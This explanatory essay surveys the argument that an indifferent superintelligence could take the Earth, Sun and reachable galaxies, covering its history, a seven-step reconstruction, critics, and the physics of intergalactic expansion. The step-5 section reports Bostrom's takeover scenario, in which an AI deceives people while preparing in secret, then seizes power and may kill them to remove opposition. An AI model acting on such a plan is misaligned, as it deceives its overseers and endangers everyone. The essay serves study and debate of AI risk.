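# Could an indifferent superintelligence take the stars and galaxies humanity might have used? The argument and its critics

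## The claim and the steps of the argument

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. Some philosophers and AI researchers fear that when somebody does, it will pursue goals that do not take people into account, and will use up so much matter and energy that little or nothing is left for humanity. These resources include the Earth, the Sun, and the stars of billions of galaxies that a civilisation starting here could one day reach. The literature calls these reachable resources the "cosmic endowment".

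The fear covers two losses that can happen separately. People alive at the time might die, and humanity might lose the use of nearly everything it could have reached. The second loss can happen even if nobody dies.

### How the idea took shape

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the risks AI poses to whole societies, traces the worry first to fiction, by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to the computer scientists Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Wiener was concerned about how hard it is to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what people actually want. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, recounts that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.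 He called this the "intelligence explosion".

The cosmic half of the fear comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began from the fact that stars give off unused energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. Delay therefore means that fewer such lives are lived, and by his count the loss is huge. He still concluded that reducing the risk of failure matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can affect last years or decades. Never reaching the galaxies would therefore be far worse than reaching them late. He estimated that, for a utilitarian who adds up welfare across all lives, cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He counted as failure any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life from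 Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which includes a future in which people survive but lose almost everything.

That paper was not about AI, but Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also published in 2003, was. In it, Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals and leave it with the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. The superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This "paperclip maximiser" became the standard illustration of the problem, largely because paperclips seem harmless.

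The origin and lesson of the paperclip maximizer are both somewhat disputed. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in a community reference work, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned the idea first, on a mailing list, and has since said he meant something different by it. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal, whereas in Yudkowsky's they aim for one goal and the AI's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary from outside. Yudkowsky's version fits present practice better, since developers train a language model and then look at how it behaves, rather than writing goals into it line by line.

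Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, also wrote the most quoted statement of the fear: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an AI whose machinery could build things molecule by molecule, which would give it the power to rearrange the solar system. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public. Bostrom estimated that the reachable resources could support at least 10^58 simulated human lives if no other civilisation has got there first. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarised the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking by saying that if AIs do not care about you at all and use the world's resources for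 their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

### Indifferent, hostile and slightly caring

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. Such an AI could be hostile to people, care about them slightly, or be indifferent to them. A hostile AI would give up something to harm people, a slightly caring one would give up a little to spare them, and an indifferent one would give up nothing to do either, because it gives no weight to what happens to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats whether AI will hate humanity as the wrong question.

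Soares uses horses as a parallel in *But why would the AI kill us?* Their numbers fell sharply after the automobile arrived, although nobody had anything against them. The remaining horses are there because some people like having them around.

The argument depends heavily on the word "indifferent". Let *c* be the fraction of its resources that an AI would forgo by leaving people alive, and let *w* be the largest fraction it would willingly forgo for that purpose. It spares people if *w* is greater than *c*. Indifference means that *w* is zero, so the AI would not spare people if doing so meant forgoing even one part in a trillion of its resources. An AI with a *w* of one part in a million would spare them in that case. (If people were useful to the AI alive, *c* would be negative, and even an indifferent AI would keep them.) The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment under Soares's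 post that, because sparing people would take so few resources, even a faint preference about humanity would matter more than the side effects of gathering resources. He said the preference could be for or against humanity.

The argument does not require an AI to have feelings. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An AI has a goal, in the sense used here, if it applies that skill to bringing about some outcome.

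### The argument in seven steps

1. A civilisation starting from Earth can reach vast resources.
2. People will build an AI far more capable than themselves.
3. Its goals will give people no weight.
4. Ever more resources serve such goals.
5. The AI could take those resources before anyone stopped it.
6. It would leave humanity little or nothing.
7. Humanity would otherwise have used the resources for something better.

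The first six steps are a forecast, and the seventh is a value judgement. The forecast is right only if all six steps are true, so modest doubts about each one add up. If, for illustration, each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 26%. But people would not be safe just because one step turned out to be false. Christiano, for example, thinks a war between rival AI systems is a more likely cause of mass death than a single AI's indifference.

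Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of this kind and asked which statements he denied. Caplan (2016) answered point by point, and granted straight away that AIs are not "automatically nice". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) use a coarser scheme in *AI Survival Stories*, with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They call each way a premise could fail a survival story. Seven steps distinguish critics whom two premises would group together, such as those who think an AI could not take the galaxies and those who think it would take them but leave people a small part.

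Hardly anyone denies step 1 outright, but people disagree about the amounts involved. The step relies mainly on two hypothetical technologies: the Dyson swarm, a mass of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light, and the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds on arrival. Bostrom argued that a civilisation could settle a large part of the observable universe by building and launching just one successful probe. The outer limit is the affectable universe, the philosopher Toby Ord's name for the region that a light signal sent from Earth now could ever reach. Critics who expect fast-expanding alien civilisations think humanity's share of that region is considerably smaller than physics alone would allow.

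In two of the survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe, step 2 is false. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. The technical plateau has become harder to defend. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. AI agents have also improved at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).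 A model that falls short on most freelance projects is not a superintelligence, but any plateau would have to begin soon to keep AI near its present level.

Step 3 attracts the most varied opposition. It usually rests on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it leaves open which goals a particular training process will produce. Bostrom himself listed ways of predicting an AI's goals from its designers' competence or from a human template. Many pessimists make the stronger claim that most possible goals have no place for humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, attributes this line of thought to 12 speakers. Even if the claim is true, it is little help in predicting an AI's goals, because developers do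 not choose goals at random.

Some who reject step 3 expect developers to manage to give AI the goals they intend. Lawfare, discussing the 2025 book, listed how hard this is first among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Others expect developers to fail, but not completely. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing could leave AIs caring about humanity about as much as people would care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they would probably not let die out if saving it took very few resources. Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

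Step 4 rests mainly on instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means, such as survival and gaining resources, serve many different final goals. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could use the surplus to compute better plans for the planet and build stronger defences around it. Critics answer that taking an extreme amount generally does no more for a goal than taking a moderate amount. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as one of the two strongest objections to the convergence argument, and responds that extreme amounts would promote many open-ended goals, which can always be advanced further. The dispute then becomes whether trained systems will have such goals. Bostrom also allowed that rival superintelligences would complicate matters in ways nobody yet understood.

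Step 5 centres on an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over Earth's civilisation without human consent. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes his sequence, in which the AI comes to do most of the work of improving itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and then acts openly, perhaps first killing people to remove opposition. It might then gain physical power through an industrial explosion, in which production grows very fast once machines can build more machines without human labour. The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom compares superintelligence and humanity to a man and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if an elephant and a mouse is the better comparison.

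Other critics of step 5 rely on human vigilance. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, reconstruct their case as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", which holds that people would have chances to step in along the way. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself and point out that protection has to hold for thousands of years.

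Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman grant much of the argument up to this point but dispute step 6. They argue that leaving people a habitable corner would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, so slight concern or the prospect of trade could be enough. Soares defends step 6 by arguing that an AI with no concern at all has several separate reasons to destroy humanity. It could collect the Sun's output and let the Earth freeze, and it could also burn living things for fuel, since it can use both sources. People who have built one superintelligence might also build a second, which could be a real rival.

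*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also rejects step 6, but for a different reason. In its model, if a misaligned, acquisitive AI took everything people had, they would have reason to flee or to produce only enough to live on, leaving the AI less to take later. It therefore takes only part. This reasoning holds as long as the AI wants what people produce. An AI with its own factories would have little need for that output, and nothing in the model would lead it to share the galaxies.

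Step 7 raises questions of moral philosophy. Some critics suspect that the argument rests on a prejudice in favour of humans, and that an AI civilisation might use the stars just as well. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they too could love strange minds, whether people build them or meet them in space. They object to what they expect an indifferent AI to make, with paperclips as the extreme case. Another challenge to step 7 starts from the view that people have duties only to those who exist or will exist. Bostrom acknowledged that, on such a view, extinction is bad because of what it does to actual lives, and the lives that never begin are no loss.

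### Four outcomes

The steps can fail in different places, and the results differ in who lives and in who ends up with the resources.

| Outcome | People now alive | Humanity's share of the reachable resources | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All die | None | Steps 1 to 6 hold and the AI leaves nothing |
| Survival on a tiny share | Live, perhaps in comfort | A tiny fraction, permanently | The AI cares slightly about people, or has some small use for them |
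| Negotiated division | Most or all live | Modest to large, depending on bargaining power | People hold something the AI needs or fears |
| Human control | Live | Nearly all | Nobody builds a superintelligence, or it serves human goals, or people stop it in time |

The second outcome is usually called permanent disempowerment, and some writers consider it the most likely of the four. Measured in resources, it is almost the same as extinction. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. Even if an AI left humanity one entire galaxy, humanity would lose 99.999999975% of them, compared with 100% in extinction. If humanity kept only the Sun, the difference would be at least 100 billion times smaller, because the Milky Way has roughly that many stars.

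For the roughly eight billion people now alive, the same two outcomes are death and a life that might be better than any yet lived. In the paper that introduced his paperclip example, Bostrom remarked that if the benefits of a superintelligence were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. He was discussing how to divide the gains from a friendly superintelligence, but the arithmetic is the same whatever its motives.

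Soares and Shulman disagreed about which of the two measures should guide how people talk about the danger. Soares wrote that humanity's chance of a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo "doesn't much matter" beside securing the cosmic endowment. Shulman answered that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thought that telling them they will almost certainly die, when survival on a small share is a real possibility, would mislead them into more alarm than they might otherwise feel. Soares did not accept that he was misleading anyone. He thinks humanity is unlikely to live on in confinement, and most of the continuations he can imagine involve something he would call death.

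Collapse, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats separately from extinction and disempowerment, has no row in the table because it is not a final state. If humanity recovered, it would have lost time, which Bostrom considers a small loss. Other cases fall between the first two rows. The discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* includes a superintelligence so stingy that it lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity would then have the same small share of resources as in the second row, but everyone now alive would have died, as in the first.

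## What physics says can be reached

Step 1 of the argument is that a civilisation starting from Earth can reach vast resources. The expansion of space sets an outer limit on these resources, because it carries most galaxies away too fast for anything to catch up. How much a civilisation could reach within that limit depends on its machines, and the evidence about those machines consists of designs nobody has built.

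### Why there is a limit

In the standard model of cosmology, an unknown form of energy called dark energy fills all of space at a constant density and makes the expansion speed up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out what this means for travel. In the long run, the distances between groups of galaxies double about every 12 billion years. A light signal leaving Earth today covers one light year every year, but the map it crosses keeps stretching. Once all distances have doubled, a year of travel takes it across only half a light year of today's map, and after another doubling only a quarter. If *a(t)* is the scale of space at time *t* relative to its scale now, and *c* is the speed of light, the distance covered on today's map is

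*R* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a(t)*, taken from now to the infinite future.

Because *a(t)* eventually grows exponentially, this total never exceeds a fixed limit. Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, and Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts it at 16.6 billion. The signal will never reach a galaxy that is now farther away than this limit.

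The sphere with this radius, 16.5 billion light years, is the affectable universe. Telescopes can see farther, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light they collect set off when everything was closer together. The ratio of the two volumes is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5%, so more than 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

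The radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies. Ord had already argued in *The precipice* (2020) that the share lost matters more than the number of galaxies. A year's delay would make up for the loss if it raised the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. The same losses would apply to any delay an AI might accept in order to spare people. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left, the 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way, that gravity holds together.

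A civilisation that reached a galaxy might not be able to use everything in it. According to Ord, about 98% of the matter in the affectable universe is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. Starlight alone would still supply about 4 × 10^46 watts, compared with the 12 trillion watts humanity now controls. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a civilisation that found a better way to turn matter into energy, such as dropping it into black holes, could get far more.

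The number of galaxies a civilisation can reach depends heavily on the speed of its craft. A craft that keeps up a constant fraction of light speed reaches that same fraction of the distance light can reach, and the number of galaxies within range grows with the cube of that distance. At 10% of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth of the affectable universe, or about 20 million galaxies.

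Olson adds a limit on communication. If a civilisation expands at more than about 26% of light speed, settlers in most of the volume it finally occupies can never send a signal home, because the expansion of space has cut them off by the time they arrive. At close to light speed, this applies to seven-eighths of the volume. Olson points out that galaxies beyond this limit would be worth nothing to Bostrom's superintelligence that cares only about its home planet.

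### A design for getting there

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed plan for travel between galaxies. The paper is mainly about the absence of aliens, since Armstrong and Sandberg count millions of galaxies close enough for aliens to have reached Earth by now. They worked out how humanity could make such a journey to show that it is feasible.

Sending a fleet would take far too many resources, so each probe carries only a replicator, the part that copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They compare it to a one-gram acorn, which contains all it needs to build an oak that then makes more acorns. Data storage is not an obstacle, because DNA can already store more data per gram than a replicator would need. Their upper limit is 500 tons, the weight of the replicator in a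 cautious 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas.

The probe has to stop when it arrives, and stopping is the expensive part. A rocket must carry its fuel the whole way, and the amount it needs grows exponentially with the speed it has to lose. For a starting mass *m*₀, a final mass *m*₁ and an exhaust speed *u*, the relativistic rocket equation gives

Δ*v* = *c* tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)].

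Stopping 30 grams from 80% of light speed with a fusion rocket takes a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15. Stopping it from 99% with the same rocket would take more than a billion tonnes. They therefore use fission for probes travelling at 50% of light speed, fusion at 80% and antimatter at 99%.

A Dyson swarm built from Mercury's material powers the launches. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material into space, that half the material is suitable for collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. On those figures, one square kilometre of collector provides enough energy in five years to lift the material for several hundred more, so about six rounds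 are enough. Mercury is used up after 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years. If each round took 50 years, the work would take about three centuries. That delay could matter greatly in a struggle over the solar system, but it would put less than one part in ten million of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

Electromagnetic launchers then fire the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg aim at every galaxy directly, whereas most earlier writers had imagined settlers spreading from star to star. Reaching the farthest galaxy needs no more launch energy than reaching the nearest, though the trip takes longer. After landing, each replicator builds its own swarm and sends probes to the stars around it, so two or three stages would be enough to settle every reachable star.

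| Launch speed | Braking engine | Mass of each probe | Farthest target (billion light years) | Galaxies reachable | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

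The "six hours" in the paper's title is the time needed to collect enough solar energy to launch the fusion probes. A 15-tonne probe moving at 80% of light speed has about 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes, which need 1.37 × 10^30 joules in total. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second, so its entire output would supply that energy in about an hour. But the swarm turns only a third of the sunlight into usable power, and the launchers transfer only half of that to the probes. The probes therefore receive one-sixth of the Sun's output, so supplying the energy takes about six hours.

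The six hours cover only the launch, and the journeys take billions of years. A 500-ton replicator is about 17 million times as heavy as a 30-gram one, so with the same power its launch would take 11,400 years. Even that is short on a cosmic scale, since only about two galaxies in a million would move out of reach in the meantime.

### Twenty billion galaxies or four billion

Ord's 20 billion galaxies and Armstrong and Sandberg's 4.13 billion look like rival estimates, but they measure different things. Ord's figure is for light. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probe starts at 99% of light speed and then coasts, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes. It gets 13.3 billion light years, which gives it a little over half the volume that light could cover. (Older values for the rate of expansion account for a small part of that difference.)

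The remaining difference is in how they count galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright ones, about 0.0004 per cubic mega-light-year (a cube one million light years on each side). Ord uses a later survey estimate of 0.0009, which includes many fainter galaxies, and rounds the total up from 17.5 billion. The volume ratio of about 1.9 multiplied by the density ratio of about 2.2 explains nearly all of the gap, and the rounding explains the rest. Including the fainter galaxies raises the number of stars by less than it raises the number of galaxies, because each has fewer stars.

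Coasting reduces a probe's range even more at lower speeds. A probe that starts at 50% of light speed and coasts gets about half as far as one that maintains that speed. Ord points out that a civilisation could avoid most of this loss by breaking the journey into shorter trips and accelerating again after each stop. The table's figure of 116 million galaxies is therefore low for a civilisation limited to half of light speed.

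### What the design can and cannot show

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method "exploratory engineering", which means looking for machines that known physics allows and that people can't build now but plausibly could one day. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that machines will be able to do any task that can be done at all. Living things copy themselves, so the first assumption implies that people will eventually be able to build self-copying machines. The second makes the size of the job much less of an obstacle, because machines can build more machines.

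The method can show that a plan breaks no known law of physics and that enough energy would be available to carry it out. It is much weaker at showing when anyone could build the machines, or whether they would work. Armstrong and Sandberg say that checking a design against physics is far easier than showing that people could achieve it. A plan with many parts can also fail if any one of them fails, although they answer that most parts have substitutes.

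Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes would deteriorate over generations of copying. Even if the software stays perfect, a machine that cuts and welds slightly inaccurately builds a slightly worse machine, which then builds a worse one still. In his toy model, each generation loses 5% of the previous generation's function, and copying stops when function falls below 10% of the original level, after about 45 generations. With stars five light years apart, the probes never get more than about 225 light years from home.

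Direct launches largely avoid this because they need only two or three stages. At a 5% loss per stage, the third generation would still have 86% of the original function. But this counts only the journeys, and growing from a 30-gram replicator to a Dyson swarm takes about 80 doublings of mass. If each doubling were a round of machines building machines with a 5% loss, the work would stop long before the swarm was finished. The replicators therefore have to copy themselves accurately even if they make few journeys.

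Living cells copy their own machinery accurately enough that errors settle at a steady rate instead of building up, and Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle make probes that do the same. He argues that nobody would bother, because beings who live for a few thousand years at most would rather have a cheap, quick probe than one that works for ever. This argument depends on the builders having short lives, so it has little force against an AI that could last indefinitely and whose goals concerned the distant future.

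At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg propose leaving the probes unshielded and sending spares. The number needed for one to arrive is *R* = exp(*dAρ*), where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies, *R* is about 31, and they would launch 40. *R* grows exponentially with *ρ*, so with ten times as much dust, each of those galaxies would need roughly 700 trillion probes.

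The paper identifies dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design, and says that ten times the dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group. By its own formula, however, ten times the dust cuts the range of 40 probes to a tenth, which still leaves about a thousandth of the galaxies, or 4 million, within reach. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg said that even 36 times the assumed density would leave the local supercluster within reach. Stopping to build new probes along the way would extend the range further.

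Dust is a harder problem inside galaxies, where it can be millions of times denser than between them. Sandberg thought shielding could protect against it, but he based this on an informal, unpublished analysis. He also said nobody has measured how common the larger, more dangerous grains are, and he put that first on his list of things to find out.

Nobody has built a machine that can land on bare rock and copy itself, or one that still works after a billion years. Fuel decay is also a problem. The fusion reaction that Armstrong and Sandberg use burns tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so no probe could carry it between galaxies. Deuterium is stable and releases about as much energy per kilogram if it burns completely, so a fusion probe could use it alone. The problem is harder for the fission probe, because half of its uranium-235 decays every 700 million years and its farthest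 targets are more than eight billion years away.

Rocket efficiency has an even larger effect. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that it hardly matters whether the launch takes six hours or 15 years. But with 500-ton replicators, a fusion engine 45% less efficient than the one in the paper would make the launch take a billion years. By Ord's figures, about a fifth of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach by then. Sandberg suggested that critics look for basic limits on efficiency or on how small a replicator can be.

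A probe may be able to brake without a rocket by using a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field drags against the thin gas in space. By one estimate, such a sail could slow a probe from 99% of light speed in about two centuries. Nearly all of a fusion probe's mass is braking fuel. If a sail of negligible weight did all the braking, launching even 500-ton replicators at 80% of light speed would take about eight days instead of 11,400 years, so the replicator's size would hardly matter.

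These objections weaken the case for the larger numbers more than the case for step 1. To refute step 1 entirely, a critic would have to show that no self-copying machine could ever travel between stars by any method, and none of the objections comes close to that. Even the Sun alone gives off about 30 trillion times as much power as humanity now controls. It is much less certain whether 4 billion galaxies could be reached or only a few million.

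### Whether dark energy is constant

The limit of 16.5 billion light years assumes that the density of dark energy never changes. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, which equals −1 if the density is constant. Ord explains that for any value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. Above −1/3, the limit disappears, and a traveller could keep reaching new galaxies forever. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

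New data have cast doubt on the assumption that dark energy is constant. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) reports the second round of distance measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies. Combined with data on exploding stars and the afterglow of the Big Bang, these measurements favour dark energy that changes over time. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) combined data on 2,884 exploding stars and found a preference for change at 3.3 sigma, a result that chance would produce about once in a thousand tries if dark energy were constant. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before claiming a discovery. In the same study, a Bayesian comparison, which penalises the more flexible theory for its extra freedom, gave only weak support for changing dark energy.

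Other results from 2026 also support this, but not conclusively. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard model. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026) found that two separate surveys of how gravity bends light each favour the same kind of change, but only when combined with other data, including supernovae. According to *SPT-3G D1* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on which datasets are included, and two of the three supernova collections now give less than 3 sigma. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026) similarly reports that the preference appears only when researchers combine several ways of measuring distance. A small error in matching one kind of measurement to another could therefore produce some or all of the preference.

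In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul made the more radical suggestion that the expansion of the universe is not accelerating at all. But Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, and Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) both reported that it is.

If dark energy is changing, the effect on step 1 depends on how it changes in the future. *Supernovae Unite* fits the formula *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), where *a* is again the scale of space, and finds *w*₀ = −0.86 and *w*ₐ = −0.60. If the formula is extended into the future, *w* rises above −1/3 when the universe is a little under twice its present scale, and dark energy would then stop driving the acceleration. But *TDCOSMO 2026* describes the formula as a convenient way to fit data, not a physical theory, so it isn't a reliable guide that far ahead.

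Fading dark energy would generally put more galaxies within reach, because fewer would recede too fast to catch. The main exception is a "Big Crunch", in which the expansion reverses and the universe collapses. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls that a remote possibility. Ord doubts that an unlimited universe would mean unlimited resources, since most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived and other civilisations would claim some of the rest. Doubts about dark energy therefore make the amount of resources within reach less certain, but give little reason to think it is small.

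### How soon growth would use up Earth's supply

Vast resources can still run out quickly if demand keeps multiplying. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how quickly. (Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan School, and Smith works for the space company Blue Origin.) If demand starts at *D*₀ and grows at a steady rate *r*, it reaches a supply *S* after a time

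*t* = ln(*S*/*D*₀) / *r*.

Because of the logarithm, a supply a thousand times larger lasts only 46 years longer at 15% growth. The following times are based on their figures and start from present world demand of 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules).

| Limit | 1% growth a year | 3% growth a year | 15% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 910 years | 300 years | 61 years |
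| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to boiling point | 1,000 years | 330 years | 67 years |
| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 years | 680 years | 147 years |
| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 3,060 years | 1,020 years | 204 years |

The 15% is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which made up only 1.5% of the world's total in 2024. Applying it to all energy use from the first day makes the times in the last column too short. Starting from AI's actual share would add roughly 40 years to the dates for sunlight and the Sun. Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation uses a better method, in which AI demand grows at 15% and all other demand at 2%. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and the deuterium runs out in 2200.

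Something would probably slow the growth first, so none of this is a forecast. Nachtrieb and Smith list rising energy prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data as possible causes. The heat would be a disaster for everyone on Earth long before the surface boiled. An AI that did not care about people might not slow down for that reason, provided its machines could withstand the heat or had moved into space. People could then die from its energy use on Earth well before any probe reached another star.

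Distant galaxies would add enormously to the total a civilisation could ever use, but it would reach them far too late to sustain such growth. A civilisation can add new stars only as fast as it can travel, so its supply grows with the cube of time at best, while demand grows exponentially. If demand grows by 15% a year, even expansion at the speed of light falls behind once the frontier is 20 light years from the Sun, a little over 30 years after demand has outgrown the Sun.

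## Philosophical and mathematical arguments about what an AI would want

An AI would take the galaxies within its reach only if it had a use for them. Step 3 of the argument is that an indifferent AI's goals give no weight to people, and step 4 is that ever more resources serve those goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about both steps by asking what follows from having any goal at all, without studying particular machines.

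### Whether intelligence settles an AI's goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be kind just because it was intelligent. Planning works in much the same way whatever the goal, so an agent can get better at it without changing its goal. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) illustrates this with chess computers, which can differ in skill while all having the same goal.

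*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to a "switcheroo" in which people defend the modest claim that such combinations are possible, then rely on a stronger claim about how likely dangerous goals are. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, connects the two claims with a separate premise that it is hard to be confident, before anyone deploys an AI, that training has given it the intended values. He does not defend this premise and thinks it is unclear whether it will prove true.

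Müller and Cannon have a more basic objection. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the first premise it means general intelligence, a greater degree of the broad ability people have. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. The conclusion does not follow if the meaning changes between premises, and they think that keeping one meaning throughout would make one of the premises false.

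"Intelligence" could mean instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Programs that play Go better than any human have plenty of that, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it realises that it would play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and a guarantee of its own survival. Müller and Cannon answer that such a computer is considering its situation beyond the game, which is a mark of general intelligence. The word could instead mean general intelligence throughout. But people have general intelligence, and they sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. An AI that can work out that it cannot win at Go without a power supply might also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

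The best reply is that an AI could have that thought without acting on it. It might know exactly what people consider more important than Go, predict their arguments, and still play Go. An agent needs some standard to judge a goal by, and an AI whose only standard was the number of games won would find nothing wrong with its goal. Müller and Cannon foresee this reply, but they doubt that an agent could have moral insight without being motivated by it at all, and say that anyone who relies on this possibility needs to argue for it. Their examples of reflection come from human beings, who have many goals and can judge one by the others. An AI with many goals could do the same, and the result would depend on what those goals were. Reflection might not even help people, because, as Müller and Cannon note, a superintelligence might accept existing arguments that human extinction is the best ethical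 outcome.

### Why different goals may call for the same means

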